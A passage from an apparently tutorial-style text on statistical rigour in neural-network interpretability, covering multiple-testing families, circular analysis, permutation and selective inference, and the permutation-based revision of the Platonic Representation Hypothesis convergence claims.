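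Even perfect FDR control would address only the statistical relation between features and labels. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features with Benjamini-Hochberg and then intervened on them. In one example, chosen after the main analysis, setting the top-ranked of 39 selected features to zero barely changed the probability of the correct answer, "Turkish". Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

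### What counts as one family

Each of these corrections applies to a set of tests, called a family, and the researcher decides which tests belong to it. Testing 24,576 features in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers for one concept takes 294,912 tests, and testing them for ten concepts takes nearly 3 million. If the claim is that at least one feature in the model represents at least one of these concepts, all of these tests belong to one family. If the researcher chose one layer and one concept in advance, the family is the 24,576 tests for that layer and concept.

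The max-statistic test extends to larger families of hypotheses. To test several layers at once, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer and records the largest standardized statistic over all layers and features. The same approach works for comparing pairs of layers, which a later section covers.

The choice of family has a less obvious effect on the FDR, because adding features that clearly differ can let a doubtful one pass. Suppose the researcher adds 20 features to the earlier list of eight p-values, all certain to differ between the groups and with p-values near zero. The p-value of 0.045 is now at rank 26 of 28, where the threshold is 0.046, so it passes. The FDR is still controlled over the whole list, but that control is no longer guaranteed among the original eight features.

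Published papers group tests into families in different ways. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups them by the claim they support. Seven of the 16 results in its main family were significant before Holm's procedure and six afterwards. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) mostly uses one family of 6 to 24 tests per figure panel. Grouping by panel is convenient, but if a claim rests on several panels, the tests behind it belong in one family.

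The second paper also shows how family size interacts with the number of random draws. With 1,000 bootstrap samples, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1001, just under 0.002. The first Benjamini-Hochberg threshold in a family of 24 tests is 0.0021, so a single strong result can still pass, but it could not in a family of 26 or more.

A family of tests can be larger than it looks. An experiment with three factors has seven main effects and interactions, though few people would think of it as seven tests. According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a researcher who checks all of them has a 30% chance of at least one false positive. In a journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues complained of a worse practice, in which researchers corrected some comparisons and not others, depending on the results.

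*Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* recommends that researchers state how many voxels they tested and label uncorrected results clearly. The equivalent for a neural network would be to state how many features, layers, concepts and prompt sets they tested, including those that yielded no findings.

Unreported attempts are the hardest to deal with, because readers cannot correct for tests they don't know about. Suppose a researcher tries 20 independent sets of prompts, corrects for the number of features each time, and reports only the set with the lowest adjusted p-value, 0.03. If no feature has any relation to the labels, the chance of at least one adjusted p-value this low can be as high as 46%. If the researcher kept a record of the attempts, the correction can cover the tests from all 20. Otherwise the safest course is to test the chosen features again on new prompts, correcting only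 for the number of features retested.

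## Choosing and testing on the same data

Corrections for multiple tests work when the researcher can list the tests, but many choices in interpretability research are harder to list. A researcher may read a neuron's top examples and write an explanation, pick the layer where a probe works best, or adjust a steering vector until it has an effect. If the researcher then tests the result on the same data, the analysis is *circular*. The choice depended partly on chance patterns in the data, and the same patterns inflate the test result.

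### The best of 1,000 noise features

Suppose the activations of 1,000 features are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A researcher runs 20 prompts about chess and 20 about other subjects, then picks the feature whose average activation on the chess prompts most exceeds its average on the others. For any one feature, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/20), or about 0.32. The largest of the 1,000 differences is typically about 3.2 standard errors above zero.

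| Measure for the chosen feature | The 40 prompts used to choose it | 40 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | about 1.0 | about 0 |
| p-value, ignoring the choice | about 0.0006 | equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Accuracy when used to detect chess | about 70% | about 50% |

A max-statistic test on the original 40 prompts would usually have prevented this false positive, because its 5% threshold here is about 3.9 standard errors. But it would not correct the estimated size of an effect. A feature with a true difference of 0.8 passes that threshold only if its measured difference is at least 1.23, which is more than 50% too high.

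### Double dipping in neuroscience

Two papers from 2009 led brain-imaging researchers to debate this problem. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called it "double dipping" and found it in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals had published in 2008. In one demonstration, they chose voxels using all their data before dividing it into training and test sets. A classifier then appeared to identify the task people were performing with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy for the task fell to chance, and accuracy for the type of object people were looking at fell to about 75%, which was still significant.

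Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, surveyed the researchers behind 55 studies and got details of 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had picked voxels that correlated with a behavioural measure and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To show that this procedure can produce a strong correlation by chance, Vul and colleagues compared the temperature at an Alaskan weather station with 3,315 financial instruments over ten trading days. The instruments they selected for correlating with the temperature had an average correlation of −0.87 with it.

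Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.*, wrote that the argument was overstated and that the field already knew its main points. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also did not think every affected paper was wrong in its main claims.

Using data twice is harmless if the choice of what to test is independent of the test statistic under the null hypothesis. For example, a researcher can discard rarely active features before a permutation test, because shuffling the labels does not change which features are rarely active.

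### Explanations written from top examples

Researchers often explain a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations can depend on the dataset. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

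Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether these were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples for neurons and in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But they also both found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets of top examples for random directions. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

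Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences for almost any direction look alike, as the top images did in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the top sentences from two datasets come from different regions. A third reason is that some annotators see patterns more readily than others.

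New Quora questions would probably have confirmed the explanation about songs. Held-out text from the same source guards against luck but not against this illusion, so some of the test data should come from other sources. The paper found that within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23–30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

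Later work has responded in several ways. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next token, and checked that each set of top prompts came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, had one language model explain 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons from another model, then use the explanations to predict their activations on held-out text. The predictions were significantly better for the features.

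Another test is to write new text that fits the explanation and see whether it activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, described as web development instructions. The new texts did not activate it at all. An explanation that named the programming language Dart worked much better. This example was chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so it does not show how often published explanations fail.

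### Best layers and tuned steering strengths

Testing a probe on held-out data prevents memorization of the training data from inflating its accuracy, but choosing the best layer by held-out accuracy can still inflate the reported result. Suppose a researcher trains probes on 24 layers that carry no information about a label, tests each on the same 200 held-out prompts, and reports the best. If the layers' results were independent, the best accuracy would average about 57%, and the chance that at least one layer would pass a 5% test would be 71%. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

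Steering experiments involve even more choices. A researcher who tries ten strengths at three layers has 30 settings. If each has a true success rate of 30%, the best result on 50 prompts will be about 43% when the results are independent. Comparing that result with a random vector at a single setting would favor the steering vector. The researcher should either test the random vector at all 30 settings and use its best result, or choose the setting on one set of prompts and test it on another.

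### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to choose on one part of the data and test on another, keeping related prompts in the same part.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Suppose one of the 1,000 features in the earlier example is real, with a true difference of 1.0. A max-statistic test on all 40 prompts detects it about 24% of the time. If the researcher instead picks the best feature on 20 prompts and tests it alone on the other 20, the chance falls to about 12%, mainly because the feature picked is usually noise. But splitting also works when the researcher chooses a feature by reading the examples and can't express that judgment as a formula. New prompts are often easy enough to get that the researcher can collect a second set instead of dividing the first.

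Testing on new prompts does not help if the score itself measures the wrong thing. Guo and colleagues selected SAE features on 7,063 prompts and tested interventions on another 1,755, so luck in the selection could not carry over. Even so, correlations between features and the model's answers predicted the effects of interventions poorly. Among ablations that had some effect, a linear probe predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for the model's gradient. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change when a feature is inactive there, which may explain why it was right less than half the time.

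They also prove that more data of the same kind may not solve this. If the activations never vary along some direction on natural prompts, two networks could give identical outputs on all those prompts but respond in opposite ways when a researcher pushes the activations along that direction. No score based only on the observed activations and outputs can distinguish the two networks. The gradient can, because it measures how the output would respond to a small push. Sets of features selected by gradient also had larger average effects on the held-out prompts than sets selected by correlation.

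Circuit research has a similar problem, according to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). Researchers often use the same faithfulness score to search for a circuit and to evaluate it. To compute the score, they replace the signals outside the circuit, which changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. The paper compared ready-made circuits of equal size and found that the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well can get the better score. A search using this score can therefore select the worse circuit, and evaluating that circuit with the same score will not reveal the mistake.

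### Repeating the selection inside every permutation

If a program makes the whole selection, the researcher can rerun it on each shuffled dataset. The program then has the same opportunity to find a lucky result in each shuffled dataset as it had in the original data. The max-statistic test is the simplest case, since it picks the best feature again after each shuffle.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) do this for a much longer search. They give the language model Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, either 50 B's and 150 C's or the reverse, and then have it choose between "various" and "successful". Neither answer is correct. The *count effect* is how much the model's preference between the two words changes with the number of B's. They search for a small set of attention heads that produces this effect.

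1. Rank all 384 heads by how much their direct contribution to the preference changes with the count, and keep 192.
2. Ablate and patch each of these heads separately, and keep the best 48.
3. Build a set by repeatedly adding the head that most improves the set's joint score on ablation and patching. Stop when the set passes two thresholds or reaches 12 heads.

Li and colleagues call their test a *selection-matched null*. It pairs each prompt that has many B's with a matching prompt that has few. The null hypothesis is that the labels "high" and "low" are exchangeable within each pair. In each of 99 trials, the program swaps the two labels in each pair with probability 1/2, then repeats all three steps. It chooses swaps separately for the prompts used in the search, those used in the evaluation, and those that supply activations for patching, but always makes the same choice for copies of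 the same pair.

The trials all use the same network, prompts, shortlist sizes, 12-head limit and stopping thresholds. The search score normally divides by the count effect, which is close to zero after many swaps. Li and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the divisor, based on the spread of all the outputs, which swapping labels cannot change. They do not use a divisor in the final test statistic, which averages how much of the count effect disappears when the program ablates the heads and how closely patching them reproduces the effect.

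They declare a target untestable if either the search or the evaluation has fewer than eight different pairs. This rules out three of their four ways of ordering the symbols. Putting all the B's first, for example, gives only one prompt for each count, so the 96 evaluation rows are copies of a single pair. With one pair in each of the three sets of prompts, there would be only eight combinations of swaps. Swapping all three pairs reverses every difference and leaves the test statistic unchanged, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/4.

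Only the random ordering qualified. None of the 99 trials matched its test statistic of 2.69, so p = 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 trials. The 95% interval for the true chance of a match still extends up to 3.7%.

This test accounts for the search, but its null hypothesis is easy to reject. The test statistic cannot exceed the size of the count effect. After random swaps in 96 similar pairs, the average count effect usually falls below about a fifth of its real size, so the statistic will be small whichever heads the search picks. A small p-value is therefore mostly evidence that the model responds to the number of B's. Li and colleagues also evaluate the heads found with swapped labels on the real labels, which is closer to testing whether the search found special heads, but they treat this only as a diagnostic.

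Their better evidence for the heads comes from a task they did not use to select them. They chose eight heads using only symbolic prompts with yes/no answers, then ablated them while the model judged, from natural-language prompts, which of two claims more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random heads from the same layers.

### Selective inference

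*Selective inference* calculates a p-value that takes the choice into account without setting data aside. It compares the result only with hypothetical datasets that would have led to the same choice. Suppose the best of the 1,000 noise features is 3.24 standard errors above zero and the second best is 2.9. The first feature was chosen because it beat the second, so the relevant probability is

P(Z ≥ 3.24) / P(Z ≥ 2.9) = 0.0006 / 0.0019 = 0.32,

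where Z is a standard normal variable and the features are independent. The apparent p-value of 0.0006 becomes 0.32.

The method can lose a lot of power when two candidates are close. If the best two features are 6.0 and 5.9 standard errors above zero, both are almost certainly real, but the same formula gives a p-value of 0.54 for the first. The method also needs a mathematical description of the selection rule, which is rarely available when a person came up with an explanation by reading examples. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reviews the field. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) applies the approach to neural networks, and *si4onnx* (2025) is a software package for using it with deep learning models.

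### Checking results as they arrive

When to stop collecting data is also a choice. A researcher who runs an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 19% of the time.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes *confidence sequences* for experiments that intervene on a network. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The method is therefore *anytime-valid*, meaning that the researcher can check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

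The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance over all possible stopping points, with less for later ones. After 5,000 measurements of a score between 0 and 1, the interval is ±0.046, compared with ±0.019 for a similar method that allows only one look. A more efficient version assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible value of the true average. Each gambler starts with $1 and makes bets that are fair if that value is correct, in which case the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval contains the values whose gamblers have less than $20.

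Asiaee tested both versions on circuits in GPT-2 small for naming the recipient. The score was the share of the model's normal behaviour recovered by restoring the circuit's activations. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 357 measurements to establish an average score of at least 0.95. The simpler method could not do so with 2,000.

The researcher can also look for failures adaptively, by testing more interventions like those that have already failed. The method gives these extra tests less weight, so that the average still describes the original mix of interventions. Adaptive testing helps find failures but can slow certification. In one experiment on an image classifier, certification took 131 measurements instead of 64.

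Choosing the best of several circuits still requires a correction, and Asiaee suggests Bonferroni's. The guarantee also covers only the chosen score and mix of interventions. In the image classifier, several simplified versions of the network had a fidelity above 0.9 when each coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, but none exceeded 0.69 when the chance was 50%. In GPT-2, a circuit with 3 heads scored 0.964 and the one with 13 scored 0.972, so a precise interval around this score is little help in judging which circuit is more complete.

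### Predictions registered in advance

A researcher can also write down the prediction, the test and the threshold for success before the test data exist. This guards against bias from informal choices that no program can repeat, such as dropping an explanation after looking at a plot.

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) builds a three-stage procedure, Predict-Intervene-Validate, around this idea. The researcher first registers a prediction and tests it on new networks, then intervenes on the proposed mechanism with suitable controls. Finally, the researcher tests whether the claim also holds under different conditions, without adjusting any settings.

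Bugaud applied the procedure to the claim that some dimensions of Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network, do not vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the registered prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. Changing the weights of the proposed mechanism disrupted it in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds, and without registration readers might have heard only about the other two.

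Elman networks are small enough to train by the hundred, so new networks can easily serve as test cases. For a claim about one large language model, no such supply of new networks exists, so the registered prediction would usually have to concern new prompts. It would then support a claim about that model, but not about how similar models work.

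## Measuring similarity between networks: a finding revised by permutation

Researchers who compare two networks often search every pair of layers and report the highest similarity score. Chance can inflate this score, just as it can inflate the score of a probe's best layer. In 2026, a permutation test that repeats this search for each permutation led to a revision of the well-known claim that large vision models and language models are coming to represent the world in the same way.

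### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph and its caption both derive from the same scene, so on this view, models that learn enough from either one will develop the same internal representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

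For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each image, they found the ten other images with the most similar activations, did the same for its caption, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

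They had first tried a stricter measure, centered kernel alignment, but found only a very weak trend. They argued that it may not matter whether two models agree about unrelated things, such as how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

### Two measures of similarity

The measure based on lists, *mutual nearest neighbours*, finds each input's k nearest other inputs in each network and computes the share that the two lists have in common. It then averages this share over all inputs.

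*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement of the inputs. In its linear form, it is

CKA = S(A, B) / √(S(A, A) × S(B, B)),

where S(A, B) is the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in network A and every neuron in network B. If each network has only one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two.

In this invented example, two networks with one neuron each process six words.

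| | cat | dog | car | truck | oak | pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so with k = 1 the neighbour score is 1. But A places the vehicles between the animals and the trees, while B places the trees in the middle. The correlation is 0.50, so CKA is only 0.25.

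### Why unrelated networks score above zero

If we shuffle B's six activations among the words, a word's nearest neighbour in A will still be its nearest neighbour in B one time in five. CKA also averages 0.2 over all shuffles, so the score of 0.25 is barely above chance.

For n inputs, the average neighbour score of unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of neurons. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

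CKA does depend on it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider two unrelated networks with d₁ and d₂ neurons, all uncorrelated and with a variance of 1. They prove that the average value of S(A, B) is

d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1).

The true covariances are all zero, but each estimate from n inputs is slightly off, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). CKA sums d₁ × d₂ of these squares, and dividing by the sums within each network does not cancel this bias. If both networks have d such neurons, the average CKA is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs.

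Real neurons are correlated, so the average over shuffles depends on the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all shuffles as √(P₁ × P₂)/(n − 1), where P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions. A layer whose activations vary equally in 50 dimensions and not at all in others has a P of 50.

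Width also inflates the CKA of related networks. Suppose each neuron in A has a correlation of 0.5 with one neuron in B and no relation to any other neuron. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With 1,024 inputs, CKA is approximately as follows.

| Neurons per network | CKA | Average CKA after shuffling | Rescaled: (CKA − average)/(1 − average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
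| 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8,192 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The wider networks look much more alike, even though their neurons are related in the same way. In this idealized case, the rescaling in the last column recovers the true value.

Searching over layers for the highest score raises it further. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs of layers. If their chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1 for two models with two layers each. Gröger and colleagues prove that, even if the scores are not independent, the average maximum exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of pairs and σ bounds the spread of their scores.

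The effect is small in absolute terms for nearest neighbours. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score has a standard deviation of about 0.001 if we treat the inputs' contributions as independent, so searching 768 pairs raises the chance score from 0.0098 to about 0.013. For CKA, a deeper model may also contain a layer with an unusually high effective dimension, which would make the chance score much higher.

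### Calibrating the score

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test.

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the largest value, T.
2. Shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Recompute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the largest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
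5. Find the threshold τ, which is the 95th percentile of all the recorded maxima, including T.
6. Report the calibrated score, (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

The first five steps apply the max-statistic test to pairs of layers instead of features. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because searching for the maximum inflates the calibrated scores. In simulations with unrelated networks, scores from this shortcut still rose with the number of layers, but scores from the full procedure did not.

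The calibrated score is 0 for typical unrelated networks and 1 for a perfect match. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 becomes 0.149, so calibration hardly changes it. A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

### The reanalysis of 204 pairs

Gröger and colleagues applied this to the original 1,024 images and captions, using all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. Model width ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability rank.

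| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for bias ("unbiased") | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation; 48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that convergence in global measures such as CKA "largely disappears", while agreement in local neighbourhoods remains. They therefore propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhoods. They call it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not be true.

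"Largely disappears" is too strong for linear CKA, and "weakens" would be fair. A correlation of 0.45 means that capability still accounts for about 20% of the variation in the calibrated scores, down from 74%. The estimate is also very uncertain because the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models. With 12 independent data points, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.81, which is compatible with both no trend and a strong one. "Largely disappears" does fit the unbiased version of CKA, whose correlation dropped to zero.

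Huh and colleagues based their main claim on nearest neighbours, and that result survived the revision.

### Above chance, or growing with scale?

The shuffle tests the null hypothesis that a vision model's activations on an image are unrelated to a language model's activations on its caption. The test rejected this hypothesis for all 204 model pairs, both when similarity was measured with CKA and when it was measured with nearest neighbours. Most p-values were about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. The models' global similarity, as measured by CKA, is therefore also above chance. This is unsurprising because captions describe their images.

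The Platonic hypothesis makes a different claim, that similarity *grows* as models improve. Shuffling captions cannot test this, because it doesn't measure how similarity relates to capability. A direct test would shuffle the capability scores among the 12 language models, preferably within families, as Holmström and colleagues did for multilingual models. Comparing correlations before and after calibration is informative only if calibrated scores from different models are on a common scale, which the permutation test doesn't guarantee.

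Shi and colleagues argue that chance CKA scores may differ between pairs of layers. The threshold for the maximum is close to the highest chance score of any pair, even if a different pair is the best match. Suppose a small language model's best match with a vision model scores 0.40, and the highest chance score among its layers is 0.15. A larger model's best match scores 0.50, but one of its other layers has a chance score of 0.40. The calibrated scores are about 0.29 for the small model and 0.17 for the larger one, so the larger model looks less similar, although its best match scores higher and may have a low chance score of its own.

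Something similar happened with the first LLaMA models, where calibrating the maximum turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had and calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Nearest-neighbour measures avoid the problem because every pair of layers has the same average chance score.

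This argument does not explain the result for unbiased CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that the average score over all shuffles is zero for every pair of layers, and their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs. Calibration should therefore subtract very little, yet the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Perhaps the scores differed very little between models before calibration, or some other step in the analysis caused the drop.

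### Grouped inputs and coarse agreement

Gröger and colleagues note that similarity has no true scale to check their calibrated scores against, so they report whether there is evidence of convergence and do not claim to prove or disprove it. They also note that the test assumes the inputs are exchangeable, so inputs that come in groups need restricted permutations.

Groups in the data can greatly affect the score. Suppose the 1,024 images covered 32 topics, with 32 images each, and two networks both sorted them perfectly by topic but agreed on nothing else. An image's ten neighbours would all come from the 31 others on its topic, so the average neighbour score would be 10/31, or about 0.32. That is twice the highest score in the original study, and shuffling captions freely across all the images would give it a tiny p-value. Shuffling captions only within topics would show that the networks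 agree on nothing beyond topic.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found evidence that the real agreement is similarly coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which may include quite different things. When they expanded the collection of images and captions, up to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, still far above chance, which is below one in a million at that size. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so the drop is not due simply to having more candidates. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, staying at 1%, the score between vision and language hardly changed.

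Likewise, with a million candidates, the trend with capability vanished when measured on ten neighbours but reappeared when measured on the nearest 1%. The "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis may therefore be agreement about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the original authors, for discussing their disagreements, but their paper does not present his view.

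### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

CKA and the nearest-neighbour score differ in scale and in the information they use. CKA depends on the distances between inputs, whereas the neighbour score depends only on which inputs are closest. In a September 2026 follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these two differences using the same 204 pairs and the same calibration.

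Their global measure that ignores distances uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. All 204 pairs scored above chance, and the score generally rose with capability. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. At one setting, a link that was 10% longer in one network counted as about 0.39 of a full match. At that setting, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. The weighting was bound to lower the scores somewhat, but the trend with capability also flattened as the requirement became stricter, and permutation tests within model families confirmed this. The flattening is better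 evidence about distances than an earlier result from Gröger and colleagues, who found no significant similarity for many pairs of networks using a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs. That version gave raw scores near 1 for almost any pair, so it had little chance of detecting real agreement.

The tree result is weaker evidence of global convergence than it looks. As Shi and colleagues point out, every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example with six words, the two trees share three of their five links (cat–dog, car–truck and oak–pine), even though the networks arrange the three groups differently. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links, which would explain why the tree and neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across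 the 204 pairs. The remaining shared links were more numerous than chance would produce, but had no established trend with model size.

### Newer models and better captions

The original trend may also depend on the choice of models and captions. Koepke and colleagues measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, and found that recent language models did not continue the trend on the Wikipedia data. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision model, DINOv3, and measured capability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation between capability and the neighbour score was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. With the detailed captions, the correlation was still 0.66 after calibration, and it fell only to 0.59 when the captions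 were summarized to a tenth of their length. Length alone therefore does not explain the difference, and Herbst and colleagues suggest that the captions need to be clean and visually informative.

They report p = 0.001 for the correlation of 0.66, but that p-value treats the 21 models as independent, although the models come from only six families. The trend also depended on the kind of capability, as scores on a test of mathematical reasoning did not correlate significantly with similarity.

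In the same study, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models had neighbour scores above 0.3 when captions were informative, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These pairs also scored higher than CLIP, whose image and text parts were trained together to match. Yet only CLIP can match images directly with captions, so a higher neighbour score does not necessarily mean that two networks' representations correspond better.

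## Comparing a model's behaviour under two conditions

Randomization tests also work on a model's outputs. A researcher might compare two models on the same questions, one model under two system prompts, or one model before and after ablating a circuit. Claims about internals often depend on comparisons like the ablation one, because the usual way to show that a component matters is to change it and see whether the outputs change. In all three cases, the researcher can use the same test prompts in both conditions, so the results come in pairs.

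### Flipping signs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new system prompt changes the length of a model's answers. For each of ten questions, the researcher samples one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The new answers are longer by 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 words, an average of 55.

The null hypothesis is that the system prompt does not affect the model's answer to any question. The two answers to a question are then independent draws from one distribution, so either was equally likely to come from the new system prompt. Swapping them flips the sign of the difference. With ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely combinations of signs. The average difference is 55 only if every sign is positive and −55 only if every sign is negative, so the two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

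This is a *sign-flip test*. If one of the ten differences had gone the other way, the p-value would depend on which one, whereas a test that only counted how many answers got longer would give the same p-value in each case.

| Result | Sign-flip p-value | p-value from counting directions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten answers longer | 2/1,024 = 0.002 | 2/1,024 = 0.002 |
| The 10-word difference reversed | 4/1,024 = 0.004 | 22/1,024 = 0.021 |
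| The 100-word difference reversed | 86/1,024 = 0.084 | 22/1,024 = 0.021 |

### No effect on any prompt, or none on average

The null hypothesis above is *sharp*, meaning that under it the system prompt has no effect on any question. Rejecting it shows only that the system prompt affects at least one question. Researchers usually want to know the average effect, and the sign-flip test can give badly wrong results about that.

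Suppose an instruction to double-check every step lowers a model's score by 1 point on 90% of questions and raises it by 9 points on the other 10%. The average effect is zero. But a random set of ten questions has a 0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance of containing only questions on which the score falls, and the researcher would then report a harmful effect with p = 0.002. The test correctly rejects the sharp null hypothesis, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the instruction lowers scores on average. As a test of whether the average effect is zero, the sign-flip test is exact if the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, and approximately valid if there are many questions.

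The test can also miss an effect that cancels out across questions. If an instruction raises the score on half the questions and lowers it equally on the rest, the average difference will be near zero. Using the average *absolute* difference doesn't help, because flipping the sign of a difference leaves its absolute value unchanged. To detect such an effect, the researcher would need several answers per question in each condition, and could then shuffle them within each question.

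The distinction between equal averages and exchangeable scores also matters when there are more than two conditions. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, look for a model's ancestors by scoring how similar its outputs are to those of many candidates. Their null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally similar to the model on average, and they test it by shuffling the scores among the candidates within each prompt. Even if the averages are equal, one candidate's scores may vary much more between prompts than another's, in which case the scores are not exchangeable. Their theorem therefore guarantees a valid p-value only in the limit as the number of prompts grows. In practice, with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of cases and returned an average of 2.1 models.

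### What is still random

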